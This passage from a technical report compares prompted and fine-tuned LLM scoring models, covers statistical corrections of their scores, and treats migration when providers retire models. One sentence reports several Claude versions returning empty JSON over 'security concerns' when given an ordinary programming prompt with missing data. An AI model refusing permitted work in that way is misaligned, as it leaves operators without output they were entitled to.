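A smaller problem is that Janusko and colleagues reported whichever of two soft prompts did better on the test items, which inflates the result. One started from random numbers and the other from the vectors of a sentence such as "Rate the toxicity of the chatbot response on a scale of 1 to 5". For Qwen 3.5 9B the inflation is probably slight, because the random start did a little better on every criterion and repeated runs had a standard deviation of at most 0.015.

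The human bias scores centre on 3, which the short rubric describes as mild bias, but nothing in that rubric indicates that a typical chatbot reply deserves a 3. A model trained on thousands of replies can learn this, whether it reflects a considered standard or only a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. Qwen agreed with humans slightly better (by 0.03 to 0.08) when the trained vectors replaced the rubric. However, in that test the researchers took the most likely of the five scores instead of letting the model write freely, which could account for the difference.

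*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026), however, found that prompting beat fine-tuning. Expert assessors had rated 1,001 transcribed interview answers from applicants to healthcare courses on nine soft-skill criteria, each from 1 to 7. In the prompted version, one prompt cleaned up the transcript and nine others each scored one criterion, using a low, a middling and a high example. This method reached a weighted kappa of 0.621 with Llama 4 Maverick. The best fine-tuned model, a Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, reached 0.316.

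This counts against the argument about unwritten standards, because empathy is hard to define in a rubric. Huynh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works well with detailed rubrics and less well with abstract ones. But they didn't fine-tune Maverick, so the difference between the models could explain the result equally well. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, 50 times as many as the model they trained, although it uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. The training data were also limited. The 1,001 answers covered only four questions, and 85% of the ratings were a 4, 5 or 6, so the small model was trained on few poor answers.

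The same study also found that the prompted models tended to score too high, whereas the fine-tuned ones erred about equally in both directions. A consistent overestimate is easier to correct afterwards than scattered errors. In the single-prompt tests, three examples worked best, and with four or more, the scores leaned towards that of the last example. Models vary in this respect, but fine-tuning has an advantage over a prompt that stops improving at three examples because it can use thousands.

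Small models have done better with more training data. Huynh and colleagues also ran their prompts on two sets of school essays from a public collection of about 15,000. An earlier fine-tuned system beat Maverick on one set and tied with it on the other.

Ghari, Peters and colleagues at Apple trained two LoRA adapters for the same small model (*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, 2026). With the first, the model writes short comments on a text, such as on a summary's accuracy and coverage. With the second, it reads those comments and gives a score. The commenting adapter is first trained to imitate a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Reinforcement learning then rewards each comment by the log probability that the scoring model assigns to the human score after reading the comment, so comments that lead to the right score become more common.

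| Items scored | Trained small model | Best prompted model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview answers (Huynh and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.62 | Weighted kappa |
| School essays on patience (Huynh and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.64 | Weighted kappa |
| School essays on laughter (Huynh and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.66 | Weighted kappa |
| Attempts to get harmful instructions from an assistant (Ghari and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.64 | Rank correlation |
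| Summaries of news, after training on Reddit posts (Ghari and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.46 | Rank correlation |
| Readers' ratings of books (Ghari and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.24 | Rank correlation |
| AI-generated images (Ghari and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.26 | Rank correlation |

The prompted models in the Apple tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. The trained model's lead on news summaries could be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.04. Its largest lead was on book ratings, where ordinary readers scored by personal taste, without a rubric. That fits the argument for training, though a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation in readers' ratings unexplained.

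### The same model, prompted and trained

Comparisons between a small trained model and a large prompted one mix the effect of training with the effect of using a different model. Janusko and colleagues separated the two by comparing training and prompting on the same model. They did this with four open models, and their trained soft prompts beat both the long guideline prompt and the short rubric. However, the guideline prompt had no scored examples, and nobody had tuned it.

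Lyu and colleagues offer a harder test because they compared several methods on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across eleven criteria, a plain prompt's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.449 with human scores. G-Eval, in which the model writes its own evaluation steps, raised this to 0.468, and the best method other than their own reached 0.474. Their method, which steers the model's hidden state, reached 0.579 and had the highest correlation on eight of the eleven criteria.

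Their main measure was instead the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the spread of individual raters' scores, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The untrained model averaged 0.565. Steering reduced this to 0.352, and LoRA to 0.338. But the best method that only corrected the model's output reached 0.377, achieving more than four fifths of LoRA's improvement. For an operator mainly concerned with the spread of scores, changing the model may not be worth the extra work.

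A lighter kind of training fits a probe, a small formula that predicts the human score directly from the model's hidden state. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares probes with prompted scores, calculated as the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Across four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the probe ranked items better in only 4 of 12 comparisons. On sentence similarity, it raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.768 to 0.887, but on Yelp reviews it did worse than the prompted score for all four models.

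For small open models, training on many human scores usually beats a plain prompt, sometimes by a wide margin. There is much less evidence that it beats a carefully refined prompt. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, outperformed reinforcement learning, but on tasks other than scoring.

### Labels and unfamiliar items

Training needs far more human scores than prompting does. Three people scored each of the 9,615 training replies on three criteria, for a total of 86,535 scores. If each person took one minute to read and score a reply, that is about 480 hours of work. Kleinkop and colleagues roughly halved a prompt's error with at most 163 scored messages. Janusko and colleagues didn't test how few replies would have been enough, so training may need far fewer than 9,615. Lyu and colleagues tried small training sets and found mixed advantages.

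When the reviewers revise their standard, a company can edit its prompt the same day. To retrain, it first needs enough replies scored under the new standard, and it has to remove or rescore old replies whose scores conflict with that standard.

A trained model may fit its training items too narrowly. Janusko and colleagues tested their toxicity soft prompts on ToxiGen, which contains isolated statements that don't involve customers or products. Every model did better with its soft prompt than without, so the training had taught something general about toxicity. However, the best alpha was 0.619 and the next best 0.410, well below what the same models reached on chats.

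Ghari and colleagues found a steeper drop with one of their comparison methods, which trains a model to give scores without writing comments first. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of attempts to get harmful instructions, higher than any prompted model's. When it was trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news, the correlation was only 0.25, compared with 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no training on either. When the trained model wrote comments before scoring, it matched Claude. A company that launches a new product line would also be giving its scorer unfamiliar items, and a scorer trained to work without comments might get much worse even though its weights hadn't changed.

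Prompts can overfit too. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) repeatedly revised a scoring prompt on 540 human-scored texts, using a DeepSeek model. That model's weighted kappa was 0.555 on those texts but 0.350 on 108 new ones. With the same prompt, a Kimi model's kappa was 0.71 on both sets. Whether it revises a prompt or fine-tunes a model, an operator has to hold out some scored items for testing.

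An operator could at least delete the "default high" wording from the *SPLICE* prompt. A model trained on ratings from the same generous raters would have that leniency spread through its weights or soft prompt, and the operator could detect it only from the model's scores.

An operator can also combine the two approaches. Ghari and colleagues took a weighted average of the trained model's score and a larger prompted model's score, and adjusted the weights after each new human score. On images, with human scores for 10% of the items, this raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.34. The larger model also scored every image, so the operator would lose most of the savings from using a small model.

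### OpenAI's fine-tuning wind-down

OpenAI lets operators fine-tune some of its models without owning any hardware, but it is closing that service in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI also stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

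Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model, but they can't retrain them. If the company in the example had such a model and its reviewers changed their minds about apologies in February 2027, it would have to revise the prompt, correct the scores afterwards, or train a new model elsewhere.

This strengthens the control argument, because a customer's access to fine-tuning turned out to depend on the provider's plans. It also makes training more expensive for companies that relied on OpenAI, which now need another provider or an open-weight model. If they run the model themselves, they also need machines and someone to maintain them. A small model that handles a large volume of replies may recover the extra expense through lower running costs, but that seems unlikely at a few hundred replies a day.

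### An experiment that would settle it

No study described here gives the same model and the same human scores to both a serious prompting effort and a serious training effort. Janusko and colleagues already have most of what such an experiment needs. Using their 9,615 scored replies, somebody could prepare one open-weight model in several ways:

- with the full annotation guideline in its prompt
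- with the guideline, scored examples and an automatic prompt optimiser
- with a soft prompt
- with LoRA
- with the optimised prompt and LoRA together

A strong hosted model would also get a prompt optimised for it, because that is the alternative most operators have. All settings would be chosen on a separate validation set, and the test replies would not be used until the end.

The test should vary the number of human scores, for example 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and all 9,615. Prompting will probably win with the fewest scores, and the test would show how many training needs to overtake it, if it ever does. A company with 500 scored replies could then see whether it has enough for training to win. The test should include one criterion that a written policy largely settles, such as whether a reply gives the correct refund period, and one that depends on taste, such as tone. If training works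 because it captures raters' unwritten standards, it should need far fewer scores to overtake prompting on tone than on refund periods.

The test replies should include some from a later month and some about products absent from the training data. For each method, the researchers would report the share of bad replies that scored above the threshold and the agreement with human scores, alongside the human raters' agreement with each other. If LoRA beat the optimised prompt on the same model but not the hosted model with its own optimised prompt, an operator would have reason to train only if it needed to hold the weights or cut running costs. If LoRA beat both, including on the new products, the accuracy argument for training would hold.

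## The case for correcting the scores afterwards

If a scoring model is consistently too generous, the operator can lower its finished scores without changing the prompt or the weights. Advocates of such score mappings value their predictability. A new rubric line can lower scores that the operator wanted to keep, but the operator can list in advance how a mapping will change every possible score. Mappings are also quick to fit. *Quantiles, Not Points* compared 17 methods, and each fit took under 10 milliseconds on a laptop. An operator that has kept its raw scores can also correct last year's without running the model again.

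### Three mappings for the same 100 replies

Suppose the company's reviewers and its model have scored the same 100 replies. The reviewers' scores average 3.4, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.9. The model gave 8 replies a 3, 74 a 4 and 18 a 5, so its scores average 4.1, with a spread of 0.5. It scored no reply below the threshold of 3, so none goes to a person, although the reviewers gave 14 of the replies a 1 or a 2.

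Mean-and-spread matching shifts and stretches the model's scores until both figures equal the reviewers':

corrected score = human mean + (human spread / model spread) × (raw score − model mean)

In this example, the corrected score is 3.4 + 1.8 × (raw score − 4.1). A raw 4 becomes 3.22, and the refund reply's raw 3 becomes 1.42. The human threshold of 3 corresponds to a raw score of 3.88. The exact raw cutoff matters only if raw scores have decimals, as averages of several runs do.

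Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a curve that never decreases. Among all such curves g, it picks the one with the smallest total squared error:

minimise Σ (human score − g(raw score))²

The method takes the average human score at each raw score and merges neighbouring groups whose averages are out of order. Suppose the reviewers' scores average 2.5 for replies with a raw 3, 3.35 for those with a raw 4 and 4.0 for those with a raw 5. These averages already rise with the raw score, so the method maps each raw score to its average. If instead ten replies with a raw 2 averaged 2.4 and twenty with a raw 3 averaged only 2.1, the method would give both groups their joint average of 2.2.

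Quantile matching gives each raw score the human score that holds the same place in the ranking:

corrected score = F_human⁻¹(F_model(raw score))

F_model is the share of the model's scores at or below the raw score. F_human⁻¹ takes that share and returns the lowest human score that has at least that share of the human scores at or below it. The reviewers gave 2 ones, 12 twos, 40 threes, 36 fours and 10 fives. In the model's scores, 8% are 3 or lower. In the human scores, 2% are 1 and 14% are 2 or lower, so a raw 3 becomes a 2.

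| Raw score | Replies | Mean-and-spread | Isotonic | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.42 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 74 | 3.22 | 3.35 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | 5.02 (capped at 5) | 4.0 | 5 |

Quantile matching does badly on these numbers. The average falls only from 4.1 to 4.02, because the formula can't split the 74 tied replies into the threes and fours the reviewers gave. The method needs finer raw scores, which a variant in *Quantiles, Not Points* gets from the probability the model assigns to each possible score.

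### Accuracy or the right spread

The factor of 1.8 in the company's formula enlarges the model's mistakes along with its useful distinctions. If r is the correlation between raw and human scores, mean-and-spread matching leaves an average squared error of 2(1 − r) times the variance of the human scores. Giving every reply a 3.4, without running a model, leaves an error equal to that variance. Matching therefore beats a constant only when r is above 0.5.

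The straight line with the smallest squared error has a slope of 1.8r instead of 1.8. Its error is (1 − r²) times the variance, which is never worse than the constant's. But the line shrinks the spread of the corrected scores to r times the human spread, so the scores of very good and very bad replies move towards the middle and too few may fall below the threshold. Isotonic regression also minimises squared error and tends to shrink the spread too.

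*Quantiles, Not Points* shows this trade-off in 62,621 model scores on five datasets with 1–5 scales. Quantile matching lowered the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and isotonic regression lowered it by 26%, to 0.57. Quantile matching also brought the overall distribution of scores 28% closer to the human one, while isotonic regression moved it 9% further away. None of the 17 methods gave every item the same score, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy depended on the model's scores. The median rank correlation with humans was 0.494 both before and after correction, close to the break-even point for mean-and-spread matching.

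More encouragingly, the study found that correction needs relatively few human scores. Stopping after 200 human-scored items left the error only 5–6% above its lowest level, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. Mappings also brought the errors of cheap models closer to those of expensive ones. GPT-OSS-20b had a larger error than GPT-5 before correction, and correcting both closed 84% of that gap. BiGGen Bench, where every task has its own rubric, was the only dataset on which no method reached the study's target. A raw score of 4 probably needs a different correction under each rubric, and a single mapping can only average those corrections. The study recommends a separate mapping for each criterion.

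Fitting a correction to very few human-scored items is risky. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted straight-line corrections to different numbers of these items and, with fewer than about 40, couldn't rule out that the corrections had no benefit.

### A shared set for new models

Züfle and colleagues, who rescale different models' scores onto one scale, wanted a set small enough to rerun for each new model. They drew 1,000 candidate sets at random from recorded conversations between strangers and kept the one whose mappings brought the models' score distributions closest to the human distribution. When they tested a model, they left it out of this search so that the set wouldn't favor it.

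The measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Without correction it was about 0.70. With the 32 chosen conversations, matching the mean and spread reduced it to 0.48, and a line fitted to minimise the distance reduced it to 0.41. With 32 random conversations, the figures were 0.51 and 0.48 respectively. Careful choice mattered more with 8 conversations and made almost no difference with 128. Stretching each model's scores so that the lowest and highest matched the human ones was worse than no correction, presumably because the whole mapping then depends on two extreme conversations.

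Züfle and colleagues advise anyone with a new model to run it on their fixed set of 32 conversations and apply mean-and-spread matching. When they tried mappings from these conversations on 200 customer-service calls, the average distance between the models' scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. This doesn't measure whether the models' scores agree with people's. The customer-service company could use a set like this to keep its average score steady when it changes models, but it would still need to check how many bad replies the new model catches.

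### A statistical model of the gap

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* goes further than a conversion table. It assumes that each reply has a hidden quality z, and that a person's score depends on where z lies relative to a series of cutoffs. The chance that a person gives a score of k or lower is

P(human score ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_k − z))

where a_k is the cutoff between k and the next score up. If the cutoff between 2 and 3 is −1 and a reply's z is −0.5, there is a 38% chance that a reviewer would give it a 1 or a 2. The company could send a reply to a person whenever that chance is above 30%, say, instead of relying on a single corrected score.

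The scoring model has its own cutoffs and its own hidden score:

z_model = βz + γ·x

Here x is a list of features such as the reply's length, β is a scaling factor, and γ sets how far each feature pulls the model away from human judgement. Nobody can observe z, so the fitting works backwards:

1. Obtain the model's probability for each possible score, either from its log probabilities or by running it many times (50 in the study) and counting.
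2. Find the cutoffs and the values of z_model that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. Choose β, γ and the human cutoffs that make the reviewers' actual scores most likely.

Starting from the model's probabilities helps distinguish replies with the same score. If the model gives one reply a 4 with 95% probability, and another a 4 with 55% probability and a 3 with 40%, the second is more likely to need a person's attention. The features can also change the order of two replies, which an increasing mapping cannot do. On BiGGen Bench, all six models in the study scored long answers lower than people did, so the correction raises a long answer relative to a short one with the same raw score.

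With 20 to 320 human scores and no features, the method was more accurate than the raw scores, and its probabilities matched the human scores better. Adding features brought smaller further gains. The estimates can be misleading if the method's assumptions about cutoffs and features are wrong.

The study also tried putting human-scored examples in the prompt, which did poorly compared with the statistical correction. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* instead favours using a small set of scored replies as examples in the prompt. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a company with 50 scored replies would do best to try both methods on held-out replies.

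### Correcting a pass rate

Operators often report a share, such as the percentage of replies that pass, and don't need every verdict to be right. Suppose the model passes 90% of the replies that reviewers would pass (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of those that they would fail (its specificity). If the true pass rate is θ, the model's pass rate p will be

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

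Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ, a correction that dates from 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the model passes 80% of replies, the true rate is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. At a true rate of 75%, the model's two kinds of error cancel out. Below 75%, the raw figure is too high, and a true rate of 50% appears as 60%. An improvement from 50% to 83% would look like one from 60% to 80%.

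The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human verdicts, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen replies and the model scores a very large number. The corrected pass rate then has a 95% margin of about 7.7 points either way, by Lee and colleagues' formula. The margin would be only 5.2 points if the company ignored the model and reported the pass rate among the 200 replies. Lee and colleagues also tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

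Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that another method, prediction-powered inference, is more precise in large samples. It measures how far the model's pass rate is from the human one on the human-checked replies, then removes that difference from the model's overall rate. A tuned version is

θ = human rate on checked replies + λ × (model's rate on the other replies − model's rate on checked replies)

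The weight λ depends on how informative the model's verdicts are. If they are useless, λ is 0 and the estimate is just the human rate. In the company's case, the simple version has a margin of about 5.0 points and the tuned version 4.3.

The 1978 formula still has an advantage when the company can't check new replies every week. At a true rate of 83%, the model's figure is about 3 points too low, and at 50% it is 10 points too high. If the true rate fell from 83% to 50%, a company that kept adding 3 points would report 63%. The formula would still give 50%, provided sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed.

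Sensitivity and specificity may well change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the formula divides any mistake in its inputs by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That number is 0.6 for the company's model, so a one-point mistake in the raw rate becomes 1.7 points. If the number were 0.1, the mistake would become 10 points. Fiedler also compared two language models' answers to biology questions, using the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity for both, and got a confident finding that the better model was worse. Both scoring models in the test were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A company that compares an old chatbot with a new one should therefore have people check replies from each.

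The reported defect rate is almost meaningless when the scoring model misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that scores agents carrying out customers' transactions, and found that it caught only about 20% of the known kinds of defect. If such a model reports defects in 10% of conversations, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it flags good conversations by mistake. If it reports no defects, no formula can recover the true rate.

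### Errors that no mapping repairs

With all three mappings in the table, the same 8 replies go to a person. Suppose the reviewers rated four of those as bad (a 1 or a 2), and the model gave the other ten bad replies a 4. To catch those ten, the company would have to review all 74 replies that the model scored 4. An increasing mapping can change the threshold for sending replies to a person, but it can't reorder the replies or separate ties. Doing either takes more information, a better prompt or a different model.

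Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show that corrected scores can have an accurate average and still predict individual ratings poorly. They tested 33 scoring set-ups on AI responses to workplace tasks. People with experience of the occupation had rated each response from 1 to 9. These workers rated 61.1% of the responses 7 or higher, the level for use without edits, while the set-ups' estimates of that share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Isotonic regression removed almost all of the error in the average, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variation is probably disagreement among workers that no model could predict.

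The share of corrected scores at 7 or higher was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. When Lyu and Thompson fitted the mapping to the probability that a worker would give at least a 7, the error fell to 0.1 points or less. The company should likewise fit its mapping to the probability that a reviewer would score a reply below 3. But using the same probability every time, without the model's scores, estimated the overall share about as well, so an accurate share is no evidence that the model can identify the bad replies.

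A mapping also stops being accurate when the scoring model changes. If a silent update raises the raw scores by 0.3, the company's formula multiplies that by 1.8 and raises the corrected scores by 0.54. A reply with a raw average of 3.7 used to get a corrected score of 2.68 and go to a person. After the update, its raw average is 4.0 and its corrected score is 3.22, so nobody reads it. The same reply would also have cleared a raw threshold of 3.88, so the mapping doesn't cause this failure. The mapping multiplies drift and random variation equally, so a company that monitors corrected scores needs an alarm limit 1.8 times as wide as it would for raw ones.

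Refitting may restore only part of the old agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.5 score the same research proposals, and the two versions put 33% of them on different sides of a threshold. A new isotonic mapping reduced that to 19%. A newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, so no mapping of the scores could separate those proposals.

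A mapping can also become outdated when the scored system changes, even if the scoring model and the customers' questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a system that starts writing at greater length or in a different style, which may raise the scoring model's scores more than people's. If the company's chatbot becomes wordier and more apologetic, the January mapping could overrate its replies in June, and the company would need new human scores to find out.

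## What happens when the underlying model is replaced

An operator fits a prompt, a fine-tune or a score mapping to one model, and hosted models don't last long. Verint, a customer-service software company, has more than a dozen products that use language models. It has had to replace retiring models roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026).

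A hosted fine-tune becomes unavailable when its base model is retired, while a prompt can be reused with any model. People who prefer prompts often cite this advantage, but the new model may not score the same way with the same prompt.

### Target's prompt on two other models

The US retailer Target uses OpenAI's o3 to score product recommendations from 1 to 10. The system scores a new sample every four hours and alerts staff when a score is 3 or lower. It has flagged cases where diapers and oven cleaner were recommended to someone looking at a six-pack of beer.

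Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, tested the scoring on 498 pairs, each made up of a product and a recommendation. The recommendations were split equally among related items, things to buy together, and substitutes. Two reviewers judged every pair and a third reviewer settled their disagreements, which resulted in 87 recommendations being labeled bad. The first two reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.49 (kappa), and o3's agreement with each of them was about the same (0.52).

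Target's two prompts described the three kinds of recommendation in the same words, but the second had a different response format and different scoring instructions, which Target had adjusted for o3. The comparison between models uses the 421 pairs that Target's older similarity measure also covered.

| Scoring model | AUC with the original prompt | AUC with the prompt calibrated for o3 |
|---|---|---|
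| o3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 | 0.836 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.668 |

With the calibrated prompt, GPT-5 was barely better than guessing. The 95% intervals for the original prompt extend about 0.05 either way, so falls of 0.31 and 0.19 are too large to be sampling noise. Target changed the format and the instructions together, so the test can't show which caused the falls.

The calibrated prompt also did worse on o3 itself, yet Target deployed it. Nesen and colleagues give three reasons. Software could read the answers more reliably, so fewer requests had to be repeated. The prompt produced fewer alerts, which kept them within the number staff could review. It also worked better on related items, the most common kind in live use. For these items, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 67% to 76%, and the share of good recommendations that o3 wrongly flagged fell from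 16% to 10%.

With Target's calibrated prompt, however, o3 did worse on substitutes, catching 32% of the bad recommendations instead of 63%. The published rates imply that, over all three kinds of recommendation, the calibrated prompt raised 85 alerts instead of 101 and caught 45 of 77 bad recommendations instead of 58. False alarms fell only from 43 to 40, so most of the reduction in alerts came from missing bad recommendations.

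The original prompt, in contrast, carried over well, and its AUCs on the three models were within 0.035 of one another. But the best threshold was 3 for o3 and 2 for GPT-5 and Gemini, so an operator replacing o3 with either one would still have had to reset it. Moving o3 to a new task was easier. Target kept the model and the threshold, rewrote the task description for search results, and caught 91% of the bad results on a separate test, with 76% of alerts correct.

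### Prompt transfer on other tasks

Results are milder in tests outside scoring. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on other models, using 559 chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 combinations and fell in 16. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from the prompt optimised for it, but that prompt made five of the seven other models worse. This resembles Target's result, since a large gain on one model may come from correcting that model's particular faults.

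*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4% from moving optimised prompts between models on a language-inference test. About 90% of individual answers were the same with the borrowed prompt as without it, so most of these prompts had little effect either way. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts with shortened examples usually worked on other models too, but one written for a Qwen model failed on all five others.

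Verint's experience supports keeping the old prompt. When Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement, Casey and colleagues tried the model's question-answering prompt on possible replacements and found that it worked "surprisingly well across models". They then adapted the prompt for one of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools. None of the new versions was clearly better than the original. Two raised the rate of correct answers on Verint's own test questions but not on a public set, and they also made the model decline to answer more often.

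OpenAI's advice on reusing prompts depends on the new model. Its *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends keeping prompts that are short, explicit and limited to one task, then testing them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends starting over with the smallest prompt that works. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes how a company rewrote its prompts for newer models, quotes an earlier OpenAI warning that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules.

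If the customer-service company had used the single rule that caps a reply's score at 2 when it leaves the question unanswered, an older model might still have exempted replies that ask for an order number. With a more literal model, the company would need to write down that exception, which it had never noticed it was relying on.

### The same prompt on a newer scoring model

Zhang and Yang also kept the scoring prompt fixed while replacing three open models with their successors. They distinguish three kinds of change, each of which calls for a different response:

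- The whole scale moves, but the items stay in roughly the same order. Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5. The operator can correct this with a new score mapping.
- The items change order. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals of some quality levels and more lenient on others. No conversion of the old scores can reproduce this, so the operator has to score the items again.
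- The model stops distinguishing between items, as when the newer Mistral model gave nearly every proposal the same score. The operator should not use that model with that prompt.

These categories overlap in practice. When Zhang and Yang picked the top 30% of proposals by score, 37% of the selection changed even with Qwen, although some of the selection would also change between two runs of the same model.

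The Mistral failure would have been easy to miss in a quick reading, because the model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and the same model didn't have this problem when it scored code reviews. An operator therefore has to test a new model with the prompt and kind of item it will use in deployment.

Zhang and Yang propose a test that uses about 200 model calls on items of known quality. It checks whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the items' ranking has changed by more than it does between runs of the same version, and finally whether only the average has moved. They chose the cutoffs after seeing their main results, but the test also gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of hosted models.

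An operator forced to upgrade can't assume that the newer version will be stricter or more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, made nine comparisons between successive releases of the MiniMax model. Accuracy in choosing the better of two answers never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

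### Format changes between Claude versions

A new model can also return its answer in a form that the operator's software doesn't expect. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) tested seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times per model. Code for databases and logins was fairly stable across versions, but structured output was not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python. Given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns.

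One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change, but ordinary variation between runs could explain it equally well. They used Claude's web interface, where they couldn't fix the exact version or settings. None of the prompts asked for a score, so the study is better evidence that formats can break than of how often a scoring model would break.

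A formatting failure can look like a change in judgement. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two models debated which of two answers was better, and the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. It kept no record of how often that happened. An operator whose software fills in a default score would have the same problem. Verint checked format before quality and rejected two OpenAI open-weight models because they couldn't keep to the required layout. A Qwen model had similar trouble, but adding correctly formatted examples to its prompt fixed the problem.

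### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. On 11 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down the o3 and GPT-5 snapshots (dated versions that a provider offers as fixed) on 11 December. It gave only three months' notice for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, from 14 October to 14 January 2027, without explaining the shorter period.

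The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to o3 customers, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had spent the summer recalibrating for GPT-5.6 Sol then had to choose between finishing that work and starting again with the newer model.

OpenAI was also due to close two tools on 30 November that customers could have used when changing models. One stored reusable prompts on OpenAI's servers, and the other, Evals, tested models and prompts. As of 18 November, OpenAI had made Evals read-only and had not changed either closing date. It tells customers to put their prompts in their own code and move their tests to Promptfoo, a separate program. An operator that kept its calibration on OpenAI's servers therefore had to move it as well as change models. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service.

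Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September and retired the model on 30 November. For models still in service, it also lists a date before which it won't retire them, usually a year after release, so customers can plan more than 60 days ahead. Requests to a retired model return an error.

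Google has recently redirected requests for retired models on its Gemini API to other models instead. On 18 September, it said that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and announced eight weeks later, on 8 October, that requests for it were already going to its successor.

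The rules differ on Google's business platform, where Google Cloud usually publishes a retirement date when it releases a stable model, and requests to a retired model typically fail. The date can change. In April, the *Vertex AI release notes* gave a new one for the Gemini 2.5 models.

For a scoring system, an error is safer than rerouting. When requests fail, the operator knows at once that it has no scores, whereas requests that Google reroutes may keep returning scores from a model that nobody has calibrated. Google announces the change, but an operator that misses the announcement is in much the same position as it would be after a silent update.

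A new model may not support the settings an operator used with the old one. Target ran its tests at a temperature of 0.3, a low setting that limits how much a model's answers vary between runs. Anthropic's latest interface rejects requests that specify a temperature, and Google lists the removal of such settings as a change customers must handle when they move to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator that relied on a low temperature for steady scores may have to average several runs instead.

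### A migration, step by step

Suppose the customer-service company learns that its provider will retire the hosted model in 60 days. The company has a reference set of 300 replies scored by human reviewers, who gave 50 of them a 1 or a 2.

1. **Run both models on the reference set.** The company uses the current prompt with both and scores each reply several times, which shows how much each model varies by itself. It also checks that its software can read every answer. It saves the old model's raw output, because it can't get any more after the closing date.
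2. **Compare the results item by item.** The old model catches 35 of the 50 bad replies and the new one 25. Both models catch 22 of them, only the old one catches 13, only the new one catches 3, and neither catches 12. The company makes the same comparison for false alarms.
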